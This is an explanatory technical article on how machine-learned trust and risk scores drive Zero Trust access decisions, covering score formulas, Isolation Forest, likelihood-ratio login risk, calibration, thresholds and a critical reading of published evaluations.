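# Machine-learned risk scoring in Zero Trust access decisions: how it works, how it fails and how it can be audited

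## What is a trust algorithm, and where does machine learning enter it?

Zero Trust is an approach to computer security in which the origin of an access request is not a reason to trust it. A payroll system that follows this principle treats a request from a desk at head office like one from a hotel room. Before either is granted, a central component assesses who is asking, on what device and in what circumstances. The trust algorithm is the procedure that turns this evidence into a decision. It can be as simple as a checklist, but it increasingly includes machine-learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting them to past data.

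### Why the trusted internal network failed

The older approach, perimeter security, puts a barrier around the company's network. Firewalls filter incoming traffic, and staff elsewhere connect through a virtual private network, an encrypted tunnel to the inside. Gambo and Almulhem (2025), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, attribute this model's weakness to its assumption that everything inside the barrier is safe and that threats come mainly from outside. An attacker who steals one password or infects one laptop can get inside, then move from system to system until they find something valuable. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, call this lateral movement one of the biggest challenges for US federal agencies, which had traditionally given anyone who logged in access to a broad collection of resources. The barrier had also become hard to locate, since much of what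 it was supposed to protect was now in cloud services or on employees' own devices.

The idea of doing without the perimeter is older than the term Zero Trust. The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, publicised it in 2004, and John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, set out the model under its present name in 2010. Few researchers took it up until 2020. Gambo and Almulhem link the surge in research that followed to the pandemic, which sent employees home, to a US executive order of May 2021, and to break-ins such as the SolarWinds attack. Oliver Borchert cited an earlier event in Breaking Defense's *Delving deeper into zero trust with NIST scientists* (2021), saying that the data breach at the US government's personnel office, discovered in March 2014, made the move to Zero Trust look inevitable to him.

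Borchert's text, written with Scott Rose and others, is Special Publication 800-207 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, and it is still the standard reference. NIST has since worked with 24 partners to build 19 example systems based on its principles. The US National Security Agency's implementation guidelines draw on the publication, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Publishes New Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines*, and *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026) repeats its account of the trust algorithm almost word for word. However, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that as of August 2026, 17 of 22 civilian agencies had not fully addressed the guidance from NIST and the White House budget office in their Zero Trust plans.

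### One request, from the laptop to the database

Suppose an employee in human resources (HR) opens the staff database from a company laptop. In the arrangement Rose and colleagues describe for such a case, the enforcement point, which sits between requester and resource, is split into a small program on the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database. The program intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The policy engine runs the trust algorithm to decide whether to grant access, then logs the decision.

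The policy administrator then carries out the decision. If the answer is yes, it sends the laptop and the gateway what they need to connect, such as a network address and a session key, and encrypted data flows between them. If the answer is no, the laptop has no path to the database. The policy administrator can also pause an open session to demand fresh authentication, or close it when the work ends, the time runs out or a security alert arrives. All these messages travel on a control network that is logically separate from the one carrying the data, so the laptop cannot reach the policy engine directly. Nothing can connect without these components, so an outage of the policy engine can stop an entire enterprise, according to the same document.

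What the policy engine works with falls into five groups of input:

- The access request itself: above all the resource that the subject wants, but also the requester's operating system version, software and patch level.
- The subject database: the people and programs that may ask for access, with their attributes and privileges. Some trust algorithms also draw on a record of past behaviour here.
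- The asset database: the known state of each device, for comparison with what the system can observe about the device making the request.
- The resource requirements: the minimum conditions for this particular resource, for instance a second proof of identity or no access from overseas addresses. The people responsible for the data should write them together with the people responsible for the work that uses it.
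- Threat intelligence: feeds about current attacks and malware, including any suspicious traffic from the requesting device. This is the one group that an outside service will most likely control.

### Checklists, scores and memory

Trust algorithms differ in how they combine these inputs. A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the subject meets every condition the enterprise has set for the resource. A score-based algorithm assigns a value and a weight to each source of evidence and uses them to compute a trust score, which Rose and colleagues call a confidence level. A higher score indicates a safer request. If the score exceeds the threshold for the resource, the policy engine grants the request. Otherwise it refuses the request or grants more limited access, such as permission to read a file but not change it. Unlike a criteria-based algorithm, a score-based one lets strong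 evidence on one point make up for weak evidence on another, which can be an advantage or a weakness.

Trust algorithms also differ in whether they consider the subject's recent history. A singular algorithm evaluates each request on its own, while a contextual one takes that history into account. The contextual approach requires the policy engine to keep records on every subject and the enforcement points to report what subjects do.

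The HR employee typically opens 20 to 30 staff records a day, but one day the number passes 100. A singular algorithm may let every request through, because each one comes from a valid account on a company laptop and her job includes reading staff records. A contextual algorithm can compare the count with her baseline and send an alert, because someone may be using her account to copy the database. In a second example from the same document, an accountant who tries to reach the financial system in the middle of the night from an unrecognisable location has to meet a stricter confidence level before getting access, rather than being refused outright.

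Rose and colleagues say that a trust algorithm should ideally be contextual, though not every enterprise has the infrastructure for it, and they warn against repeatedly prompting people whose behaviour fits their usual pattern. Official guidance has since moved further towards the contextual approach. The National Security Agency's guidelines treat behavioural analytics as a core capability, according to Help Net Security's *Where NSA zero trust guidance aligns with enterprise reality* (2026). In the same article, Brian Soby of the security firm AppOmni says that the attacks now succeeding take place after login. A contextual algorithm still has limits, because an intruder in the HR example who accessed only 25 records a day would stay within the baseline.

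### Four places for a learned model

Nothing described so far needs machine learning. A counter with a fixed limit would catch the HR case, and in NIST's score-based algorithm the enterprise can configure the weights and thresholds itself. A model fitted to data can take over at four points.

Machine learning can produce one of the signals that a trust algorithm uses. Rose and colleagues give the example of encrypted network traffic, which an enterprise cannot read but a learned model can sort into valid and possibly malicious using outward features such as source and destination. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026), a design for Amazon's cloud, uses an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that rates how easily an event can be separated from the rest. The framework combines this rating with eight behavioural signals in a larger risk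 score. A model used this way has limited influence because the rest of the formula can outweigh it.

A model can also combine the signals into a score. In the Amazon design a grid search, which tries many sets of weights and keeps the one that performs best, gave the reputation of the internet address the largest weight, 0.22, and an unusual login time the next largest, 0.18. These weights come from data, yet anyone can still read them. Chandrasekaran, Popoola and colleagues (2026), in *ZT-DAC*, go further. Their system guards solar plants, batteries and other small power sources, and its learned layer predicts a trust score from 0 to 100 with gradient boosting, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. No short list of weights describes the result. (How such formulas work in detail is the matter of the next section.)

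Thresholds can also come from data. The Amazon design picks the values that perform best on a validation set, while aiming to keep false alarms under 10 per cent at the boundary between allowing and restricting. *An Explainable Federated Framework for Zero Trust Micro-Segmentation in IIoT Networks* (2026) sorts industrial devices into groups, gives each group a risk score and blocks traffic inside any group that scores above a threshold. It derives candidate thresholds from the spread of the scores, either by cutting at a percentile or by using Otsu's method, which looks for the split that best separates low scores from high ones. This is convenient, but the threshold then depends on how the scores are distributed instead of on a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. For example, a cut at the 95th percentile marks about one group in twenty as dangerous whether or not anything is wrong.

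Finally, the model can make the decision itself. *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* (Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the written policy with a neural network. The network takes in raw data about the user and the resource, such as joining date or access logs, and outputs a yes or no for each operation, such as reading or writing. Administrators supply the existing permissions, including any granted by mistake, as training examples instead of defining roles or attributes and writing rules.

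Newer designs divide this work again. *Beyond Zero* (2026) describes a "reasoning engine" that runs quick checks at the moment of access and slower inference over sets of actions. In *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents supply assessments that a fixed algorithm combines.

### What changes when data set the weights

*ZT-DAC* has a hand-weighted score and a learned one in the same policy engine, so the two can be compared directly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues set the hand-chosen weights at 0.30 for request rate, 0.30 for recent denials, 0.20 for the hour and 0.20 for the reputation of the IP address. If this trust score drops, an engineer can tell how much each signal lowered it and can change a weight that turns out to be wrong. The learned score has no single number to change, so correcting it requires new training data or a new model.

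With a learned score, human judgement moves to the choice of training data and of the target, the value that the model is trained to predict. *ZT-DAC* used the output of a fixed scoring formula as the target, without giving the model the formula. The model's predictions were off by 2.07 points on average, which is good evidence that a model can reproduce a hidden formula from examples. This result does not show that the model would detect an attack that the formula overlooks, although detecting such attacks is the usual reason for using a model.

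The argument for machine learning rests mostly on scale and change. Nobi and colleagues point out that administrators of large systems end up giving some users too much access and others too little. Rules derived from existing permissions also tend to do badly on users and resources whose attributes did not occur in the data. Neural networks do better on these cases if they resemble the training data. *Zero Trust-Enabled Adaptive Incident Response using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and claims that adaptive incident response requires trust evaluation learned from feedback. NIST expects only that a contextual score will adapt faster than static policies that administrators edit by hand, and such a score doesn't require machine learning because its weights can be set by hand.

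However, it is hard to explain why a model decided as it did. The survey *Machine Learning in Access Control* (2022) reports that earlier researchers thought neural networks might be unfit for access control for this reason. Nobi and colleagues applied interpretation methods to their network and found that its decisions could be understood "to a large degree", though not with complete accuracy. Roy and colleagues still list the lack of readable justifications as an obstacle to auditing such systems.

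### Counting the errors

Any trust algorithm can make two kinds of mistake, accepting an illegitimate request or rejecting a legitimate one, and a small table of counts is enough to define the measures for both. The figures come from the learned layer of *ZT-DAC*, which accepts a request only if its trust score is 85 or more. The requests are synthetic, and "illegitimate" covers attacks and lesser violations, such as an expired certificate.

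| | Refused | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate request | 1,948 | 234 (missed attacks) |
| Legitimate request | 119 (false alarms) | 2,947 |

Recall is the share of illegitimate requests that the system refuses (1,948 out of 2,182, or 89.3 per cent). Precision is the share of refusals that are justified (1,948 out of 2,067, or 94.2 per cent). The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses (119 out of 3,066, or 3.9 per cent). Many studies also give F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (91.7 per cent), and accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right (93.3 per cent).

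Precision depends on how common attacks are. In this dataset 42 per cent of requests were illegitimate, presumably far more than in any working network. If attacks were rarer, the same model would have much lower precision, even with the same recall and false-alarm rate. The counts probably also overstate the model's performance because they add up to 5,248, the size of the whole dataset, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues had used 70 per cent of it for training.

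Rose and colleagues write that "the biggest risk" in automated configuration and policy enforcement is that these two errors, false positives (innocuous actions mistaken for attacks) and false negatives (attacks mistaken for normal activity), could harm the enterprise's security. Their warning concerns artificial intelligence and other software agents that manage security, sometimes in place of a human administrator. They add that an attacker might trick such an agent. They recommend regular retuning to correct mistaken decisions. They also expect any deployment to start with a tuning phase, because wrong settings will block requests that should go through. The length of that phase depends partly on how many wrong refusals and wrong approvals the enterprise will tolerate.

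Raising the trust score that a request needs usually stops more attacks but also more legitimate work. The rule-based first layer of *ZT-DAC* missed no illegitimate requests but refused 424 of 2,935 legitimate ones, or 14.4 per cent. A request must also pass the learned layer, which can therefore only add to these refusals. Chandrasekaran and colleagues present the learned layer's rate of 3.9 per cent as a reduction, but they measured each layer against its own set of labels. In a power network, each wrong refusal may delay a command to a battery or a solar plant.

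## How does a model turn behaviour into a score, and a score into a decision?

A trust score can be as simple as a sum of points. *Zero Trust Score-based Network-level Access Control in Enterprise Networks* (Bradatsch, Miroshkin and colleagues, 2024) describes such a score and then a more elaborate one. Security experts set the weights in both, so every step is visible, which makes it easier to see what a learned method replaces.

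### Points for trust, points for risk

The additive score starts at zero. For each signal, the enterprise lists the values that count in the subject's favour and how many points each is worth. In the paper's example, Alice, an employee, wants to open her company's code repository. She enters the correct password, which is worth 5 points, so her trust score rises to 5. Points can also be graded, so a login earns fewer the further it falls from Alice's usual hours. Bradatsch and colleagues collected 29 signals from the literature. They describe the user (typing speed, for example), the device (whether the company manages it) or the communication channel (how it protects confidentiality).

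Most of the earlier designs that Bradatsch and colleagues reviewed compared the total with a fixed threshold and gave little guidance on where to set it. Their own design calculates a new threshold for each request, called the risk level, by adding up points for nine attributes of the request and the systems behind it, such as the sensitivity of the data or whether the network is under attack. The policy engine grants access only if the trust score exceeds the risk level. In the example, the repository's server runs outdated software, which raises the risk level from 0 to 10. Alice's trust score is 5, so the engine refuses her request. If the server had been up to date, the same password would have been enough.

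These points have no unit. Five for a password and ten for an old server have meaning only relative to each other, and someone has to choose each value.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A sum of points also treats a lack of evidence about Alice much like evidence against her, since both leave the total where it was. The second algorithm separates the two with Subjective Logic, a formal method for reasoning from incomplete information. An opinion about whether Alice is trustworthy consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. A base rate *a* stands for what the enterprise knew beforehand, and is 0.5 if it knew nothing. The trust score is then:

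trust score = *b* + *u* × *a*

Suppose Alice enters the right password after five failed attempts. Bradatsch and colleagues set belief at 0.2 and disbelief at 0.6, because the failures could come from someone guessing. The remaining 0.2 is uncertainty, since she may just have mistyped. Her trust score is the belief plus half the uncertainty, or 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. The risk level is calculated the same way. For a fully patched server, the belief that access will cause damage is 0, the disbelief is 0.8 and the uncertainty is 0.2, to allow for undiscovered flaws, so the risk level is 0.1. Alice gets access because her trust score exceeds the risk level.

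She has passed the test for users, but her device and the communication channel have their own trust scores, and each must also exceed the risk level. A well-managed laptop can't make up for a doubtful user, as it could if the scores were added together. Within each score, a strong signal can still partly offset a weak one, because the algorithm merges the opinions from several signals into one and gives more weight to those with less uncertainty.

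A trust score of 0.3 would mean that Alice is more likely to be untrustworthy than trustworthy, yet she gets access because the server is in good condition. Whether she should depends on the values 0.2 and 0.6, which an expert has to supply. Bradatsch and colleagues tested only the speed of their algorithms, using dummy values. Either calculation took between 10 and 40 microseconds, and recomputing the threshold for every request made the whole decision about 7 per cent slower. They do not determine which algorithm makes fewer wrong decisions, and they concede that the more complex mathematics increases the risk of mistakes.

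### Comparing a login with the user's own history

Past logins can supply the numbers that experts would otherwise have to guess. In *Who Are You?*, Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016) used LinkedIn data to develop a method for this. The method is designed for risk-based authentication, in which a website asks for further proof only if a login with the correct password looks suspicious. It compares how common the login's features are among all users with how common they are for this user.

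It starts from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds of an attack:

odds of attack after seeing the login = likelihood ratio × odds of attack before seeing it

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this user and these features in an attack, divided by the probability of seeing them in a legitimate login. With the true probabilities in hand, no other test could detect more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. In practice, the probabilities have to come from past logins, and exact combinations of address, browser and user seldom recur. Freeman and colleagues therefore make two simplifying assumptions: that the features are independent of one another, and that attackers do not adapt them to the victim. The ratio then breaks up into one factor per feature and one for the user:

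risk score = product over all features of [p(attack | value) × p(value) / p(value | user)] × [p(user | attack) / p(user | legitimate)]

Here p(value) is the share of all logins that have this value, such as a particular country, and p(value | user) is its share of this user's legitimate logins. p(attack | value) is the value's reputation, for instance how much abuse has come from an internet address. The last factor compares how likely this user is to be a target with how often the user logs in. A new service with no record of past account takeovers can still use the formula, because an outside supplier can provide the reputations.

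Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, mostly left out the reputation term when they applied the method to a login service of the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor. Without that term, and with the user factor set to 1, the risk score is the product of one factor for each feature. Suppose a login comes from a country that accounts for 10 per cent of all logins and 95 per cent of this user's. The factor for the country is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105. If the browser accounts for 5 per cent of all logins and 1 per cent of this user's, its factor is 5, and the risk score is about 0.53. A score below 1 means the combination is more typical of this user than of users in general, so the familiar country outweighs the unusual browser.

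Now suppose she logs in with the same browser from an unfamiliar country, which accounts for 2 per cent of all logins and 0.1 per cent of hers. The factor for the country is 20, and the risk score is 100.

The user factor can change these results. If every account is equally likely to be attacked, someone who logs in twice as often as the average user has a factor of 0.5, which halves all her scores.

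If she has never logged in from that country, a simple count gives a share of zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Freeman and colleagues solve this by smoothing, which reserves some probability for values that have not occurred yet. Suppose a user has logged in nine times, each time from a different internet address. If the model allows for three more addresses, each of the twelve gets a probability of 1/12. A simple count would give each known address 1/9 and the others zero. The full method also uses the fact that addresses belong to internet providers and providers to countries, so a new address from the user's regular provider gets a higher probability than one from a country she has never logged in from.

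The amount of probability to reserve had a large effect on how many attacks the model detected. Under the first setting, a login from an entirely new country could be rated only half as probable as one from the most common provider in the most common country. Freeman and colleagues considered this far too lenient, so they assumed as many unseen addresses in each network or country as they had already seen there. With nothing else changed, the share of attacks detected at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent rose from 43 to 88 per cent.

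### Isolation Forest: how easily does a request stand apart?

The likelihood ratio works well for categories such as countries and browsers. For quantities, such as the number of records opened in a day, a common choice is Isolation Forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008) introduced in *Isolation Forest*. It needs no examples of attacks. It scores a data point as more unusual the fewer random cuts it takes to separate that point from all the others, whereas most earlier methods described normal behaviour and looked for departures from it.

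*RIFT* (2026) sets out how the algorithm builds each tree:

1. Draw a random sample of the data.
2. Pick one feature at random, then pick a random split value between the lowest and highest values of that feature in the sample.
3. Send the points below the split value to one side and the rest to the other.
4. Repeat the splitting on each side until every point is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth.

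For example, the HR employee usually opens 20 to 30 staff records a day, but one day opens 100. The first split value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 100. In seven cases out of eight it falls between 30 and 100, so a single cut isolates the unusual day. A day with 24 records has close neighbours on both sides and usually needs several more cuts.

The number of cuts that it takes to reach a point is its path length, *h*. The algorithm averages it over all trees and compares this average, E(*h*), with *c*(*n*), the average path length to expect for a sample of *n* points. *Hybrid Autoencoder-Isolation Forest approach for time series anomaly detection* (2026) gives both formulas:

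risk score = 2^(−E(*h*) / *c*(*n*))

*c*(*n*) = 2 × (ln(*n* − 1) + 0.577) − 2(*n* − 1)/*n*

*IsolationForest* in the Weka machine-learning toolkit builds 100 trees by default, each from 256 points. For 256 points, *c*(*n*) is about 10.24. A request that takes 4 cuts on average scores 0.76, one that takes 10.24 scores 0.5, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44. *Anomaly Detection in Beehives* (2021) gives the usual interpretation that a score close to 1 indicates an anomaly and a score around 0.5 or below indicates normal data.

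Researchers use the same formula for beehives and, in the 2026 paper, for a particle accelerator. It measures rarity and contains nothing specific to attacks, which is its main limitation in access control. An accountant who works through the night at the end of the financial year may be as easy to isolate as an intruder.

Isolation Forest suits some signals badly. Wiefling and colleagues tried it on part of their Telenor data and rejected it, along with similar techniques. Browser names have no natural order, so splitting them between a lowest and highest value means little. Turning each name into a column of zeros and ones helps little, because every new browser ends up in one "unknown" category that is numerically close to the familiar ones. The average user had only four data points per feature, too few for most of these techniques. Almost every login looked risky unless all its features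 matched earlier ones. Isolation Forest also took 2.5 seconds because it needed retraining with each login, while the likelihood ratio took 0.003 milliseconds.

### Learning from labelled attacks

A supervised classifier learns from past requests labelled as legitimate or malicious. The simplest kind is a decision tree, a series of tests that ends in a yes or no. *Machine Learning in Access Control* notes that people can read each path through a tree as a rule, but that single trees tend to be less accurate and generalise less well. A random forest combines many trees, and the share that classify a request as an attack can serve as its risk score.

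Freeman and colleagues used another classifier, logistic regression, to improve their own formula. The original formula weights every feature equally. Taking the logarithm of the score turns the product into a sum, so each term can have its own weight. Logistic regression finds the weights that best separate the labelled attacks from the legitimate logins. At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the fitted weights raised the share of attacks detected from 75 to 89 per cent. When Wiefling and colleagues fitted weights to the Telenor data, the exact internet address got a weight of 0.6, its network 0.3 and the country 0.1.

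The labels limit what such a model can learn. Freeman and colleagues had about 300,000 legitimate logins, the attempts from one botnet attack (a botnet is a network of hijacked computers), and a set of accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as compromised. LinkedIn was already blocking suspicious logins. Apart from the botnet attempts, the researchers could not reliably tell which blocked logins were attacks, so they left the rest out, and they warn that their examples may not be representative. An attack that nobody noticed would also be labelled as a legitimate login in data like these.

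### Learning permissions

The deep neural network that Nobi and colleagues used in place of a written policy is also a supervised classifier, but its labels are existing permissions instead of attacks. Each fact about the user and the resource is a category, encoded as a row of zeros with a single 1. The network turns these rows into a number between 0 and 1 for each operation. When Alice asks to write to a project folder, the decision engine grants the request if the number for writing passes the threshold of 0.5.

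Nobi and colleagues trained three such networks on 80 per cent of each dataset and tested them on the rest. Two of the ten datasets came from Amazon. The other eight were synthetic, with permissions that followed artificial rules. In the more difficult synthetic datasets, the researchers hid some of the relevant facts from the networks. On most of the balanced datasets, the networks granted more than 95 per cent of legitimate requests and less than 5 per cent of those they should have refused. An older algorithm that derives written rules from the same permissions made very few wrong grants, but it granted at most a quarter of the legitimate requests. The networks did worse on the Amazon data. In one Amazon dataset, 93 per cent of the examples were grants, and the networks granted a large share of the requests they should have refused.

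The threshold of 0.5 gives equal weight to a wrong grant and a wrong refusal. Few owners of sensitive data would accept that, but the enterprise can change the threshold. A more basic limitation is that the inputs in these tests describe the user and the resource but not the session. Someone who logged in with Alice's stolen password would get Alice's permissions, so the enterprise would still need a risk score to detect the thief.

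### Why a score of 80 is not an 80 per cent probability of attack

A risk score is calibrated if it matches how often attacks occur. If 80 per cent of requests with a score of 80 out of 100 turn out to be attacks, that score can be read as a probability. None of the methods above guarantees this. The points in an additive score have no unit, and an Isolation Forest score of 0.76 is based on path lengths. Subjective Logic produces what its users call a probability, but its accuracy depends on the beliefs that experts put in.

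The likelihood ratio comes closest, because it is one half of Bayes' rule. The other half is how common attacks are, and it changes the result enormously. Take the login with a score of 100, and assume that the ratio itself is correct:

| Share of attacks among logins with a correct password | Probability that this login is an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 50 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 per cent |
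| 1 in 144,000 | about 0.07 per cent |

The last row uses figures from Telenor, whose security team identified 87 account takeovers among 12.5 million successful logins. The true number was probably higher, since some takeovers go unnoticed. Even so, a login that is a hundred times more typical of an attacker than of the account's owner would most likely still be legitimate.

The ratio is not quite correct either. Freeman and colleagues drop the term for the overall frequency of attacks from their formula, because moving the threshold has the same effect as including it. They also acknowledge that IP address and browser are not independent. A phone's browser often appears with a mobile network, so multiplying the two factors partly counts the same evidence twice and makes the score more extreme. Supervised classifiers have a related problem with the frequency of attacks. LinkedIn's legitimate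 logins vastly outnumber attacks, and the researchers kept only a small sample of the legitimate ones for training. A model trained on this mixture will overestimate the probability of an attack unless someone corrects for the sampling.

Calibration often does not matter, because an enterprise deciding which logins to challenge only needs the riskier ones to have higher scores. It becomes important when the enterprise wants to weigh the possible damage against the inconvenience. A challenge is worthwhile if the probability of an attack, multiplied by the harm the challenge would prevent, exceeds the harm done by the challenge itself. At Telenor's rate, the login with a score of 100 has about a 1 in 1,400 probability of being an attack. If a takeover does 10,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary challenge, the expected harm equals that of about seven unnecessary challenges, so it makes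 sense to challenge this user even though she is almost certainly who she claims to be.

Checking calibration means grouping past requests by score and counting the attacks in each group. With only 87 confirmed takeovers in 12.5 million logins, many groups would contain at most two attacks, too few for a reliable estimate.

### From the score to allow, challenge or refuse

Freeman and colleagues use two thresholds to turn the risk score into a response. The system lets the user in if the score is below the lower threshold, refuses if it is above the upper one, and issues a step-up challenge if it is in between. The results below are for the worked example with thresholds of 1 and 50, chosen here only for illustration. The second row adds a login with her usual browser, which is used in 40 per cent of all logins and 95 per cent of hers.

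| Login | Country factor | Browser factor | Risk score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual country, unusual browser | 0.105 | 5 | 0.53 | Allow |
| Unfamiliar country, usual browser | 20 | 0.42 | 8.4 | Challenge |
| Unfamiliar country, unusual browser | 20 | 5 | 100 | Refuse |

An enterprise can manage the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms by fixing the rate of either one. Wiefling and colleagues simulated several kinds of attacker, chose the threshold that would stop a certain share of them, such as 99.5 per cent, and then replayed real logins to count the challenges to legitimate users. Freeman and colleagues instead fixed the false-alarm rate at 10 per cent. They admit that this figure is arbitrary and regard the choice as a business decision.

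How finely an enterprise can adjust the threshold depends on how many values the score can take. Wiefling and colleagues also tested a simpler model that only checks whether each feature exactly matches an earlier login. A tiny change in its threshold cut protection against attackers who connected from the victim's country from 96 to 53 per cent. With the likelihood-ratio score, such a change reduced protection very little. An exact-match score can take only a few values, so large groups of logins share the same score and cross the threshold together.

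Whether the middle response stops an attacker also depends on the type of challenge. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, can stop a botnet but not a human attacker. A code sent to the user's phone can stop both, unless the attacker has access to the phone.

### A commercial score that takes the highest level

In Cloudflare One, a commercial Zero Trust service, administrators select the behaviours to monitor, each of which has a risk level of low, medium or high. A user's score is the highest level of any selected behaviour that the user has triggered, with no weighting or multiplication. Bartolomeo, Kagan and Samborski explain this process in *Stop reacting to breaches and start preventing them with User Risk Scoring*, and Cloudflare's product documentation, *Risk score*, still gave the same scoring rule when updated in August 2026. According to the documentation, all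 behaviours are off by default and administrators can change their levels.

One example is impossible travel. When Cloudflare introduced the feature, it explained that Alice's score would become high if she logged in from Seattle and then from Sydney a few minutes later. Visiting a suspicious website or handling a malicious file also raises the score, even if the system blocks the visit or the file. The rule is fixed, but some of its inputs are scores from other systems. For instance, a device that scores 50 or less in the security company CrowdStrike's assessment triggers a separate behaviour.

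Administrators then specify in the access policy how the system responds to each score level. Bartolomeo and colleagues give the examples of barring users with a high score from the finance portal and requiring a physical security key from those with a medium score. The system can also end an open session when the user's score rises, but it cannot yet ask for additional authentication mid-session.

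Taking the maximum means that good behaviour never offsets bad. Under the likelihood ratio, a familiar browser can lower the score of a login from an unfamiliar country. In Cloudflare's system, Alice keeps the high score she got for impossible travel, whatever else she does, until an administrator has investigated the incident and reset it. But small signs do not add up. A user who triggers ten medium behaviours still has a medium score, whereas three factors of 5 in the likelihood-ratio formula multiply to 125, enough for a refusal in the example above.

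## What do tests of learned trust scoring show?

All the methods described so far score every request, whether or not the scores separate attackers from legitimate users. To measure how well the scores separate the two, researchers need requests they know are harmless or malicious. Companies rarely publish their access logs, and nobody can label an attack that went unnoticed, so researchers often generate the requests themselves.

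### A design for Amazon's cloud, tested on generated records

Yagyaraj Pandey, Om Singh and Nandini Pathak did this for the Amazon design from the earlier sections, which they call EAZTF and present in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*. The system recalculates a risk score for each action in a session, because a stolen access key passes the login check as easily as one in its owner's hands. It uses eight signals:

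| Signal | Weight | What raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation of the internet address | 0.22 | A rating below 40 out of 100, as for exits of the anonymity network Tor |
| Login time | 0.18 | Outside the user's usual hours |
| Rate of requests | 0.17 | More than two standard deviations above the user's baseline |
| Device | 0.14 | Not registered |
| Failed logins | 0.12 | More than five in ten minutes |
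| Session length | 0.08 | Far longer than usual |
| Sensitivity of the resource | 0.05 | Encryption keys, personal data or billing |
| Country | 0.04 | Absent from the user's last 90 days |

The score adds these signals to the rating from an Isolation Forest:

risk score = sum of (weight × signal) + 0.08 × Isolation Forest rating

Each signal and the rating range from 0 to 1, so the formula gives at most 1.08. The thresholds presumably apply to the score multiplied by 100. A session that scores below 50 continues. A score of at least 50 triggers a step-up challenge for the user, and at 80 or above the system immediately restricts the session and sends an alert.

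In an example from Pandey and colleagues, someone logs in at 02:47 through Tor, from a new country and an unregistered device, after seven failed attempts. The session requests an encryption key and makes 847 requests an hour, compared with the user's usual 201. It receives a score of 87.3, which can be roughly reconstructed. If the address's reputation of 12 out of 100 counts as a risk of 0.88, the device's rating of 34 as 0.66, and the other alarming signals in full, the eight signals contribute 84.6 points and the Isolation Forest would add the remaining 2.7.

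Of the dataset's 8,500 records, 60 per cent are safe, 25 per cent are medium-risk and 15 per cent are high-risk, which are the simulated attacks. The researchers trained their models on four fifths of the records and tested them on the other 1,700. The Isolation Forest reached a precision of 94.4 per cent and a recall of 91.2 per cent. XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program that learned from the labels, did about as well, with a precision of 93.1 per cent and a recall of 92.1 per cent. Pandey and colleagues conclude that an organisation without labelled attacks can detect attacks essentially as well as one that has them. However, they set the Isolation Forest to expect 15 per cent anomalies, which matches the share of attacks in the data and which an organisation without labels would have to guess.

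These figures also describe the Isolation Forest on its own. It can add at most 8 points to the risk score, so it cannot trigger a challenge by itself. The 94.4 per cent precision therefore doesn't measure how often EAZTF's decisions to challenge or restrict are correct.

### Which attacks did it detect?

Pandey and colleagues simulated four kinds of attack with valid credentials:

| Attack | Records | Detected | Mean risk score |
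|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data slowly, to stay below rate limits | 325 | 96.0% | not given |
| Using a stolen key from abroad at odd hours | 350 | 92.0% | 81.4 |
| Trying to reach administrators' resources from an ordinary account | 320 | 90.9% | 79.1 |
| Mimicking the victim's behaviour | 280 | 83.9% | 63.4 |

In a mimicry attack, the attacker watches the victim for 72 hours, then logs in at the usual times through an address in the right country and makes requests at 80 per cent of the victim's normal rate. All 45 mimicry attacks that the system missed fell within the first seven days of a user's baseline, when the system had too little history for comparison. Pandey and colleagues propose extending the baseline period to 21 days, analysing the order in which users open resources, and applying stricter thresholds to new keys. They estimate that these changes would cut the miss rate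 from 16.1 to below 8 per cent, but have not tested them. They also don't report how many of the 280 attacks fell within the first week, so the miss rate for new accounts could be far higher than 16 per cent.

It is unclear what counts as detection in this table. The paper gives the mean and spread of the scores for each attack. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 93 per cent of mimicry attacks would reach the threshold of 50, and only 3 per cent would reach the threshold of 80. Nearly all stolen-key attacks would reach 50, and about 58 per cent would reach 80. None of these figures matches the reported detection rates, so the table may count alarms from the Isolation Forest instead of challenges or restrictions by the complete system.

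According to the paper, all these results come from the 1,700 records kept for testing, which should contain about 255 attacks, but the table covers 1,275, every attack in the dataset. If the totals are right, about four fifths of these attacks were also in the training data. That matters less for an Isolation Forest than for a model that learns from labels, but the result would no longer be a test on new attacks.

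### Labels that depend on the score

A label should record whether a request was an attack, independently of the score under test. Pandey and colleagues write that they assigned their three labels "based on TRS ranges", where TRS is their risk score. Taken literally, this makes the test circular. A request would count as high-risk because its score was high, and a model using the same eight signals would be marked correct for agreeing with that score. The researchers would also have needed the score to create the labels, and the labels to tune the score's weights.

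Two of the paper's results suggest that this was not the whole procedure. First, the mimicry attacks belong to the high-risk class even though their mean score of 63.4 is in the middle range. Second, logistic regression also computes a weighted sum of the eight signals, so it should reproduce labels set by thresholds on such a sum almost perfectly, unless the scaling badly distorts the signals. It found only 74.3 per cent of the high-risk records, with a precision of 79.2 per cent.

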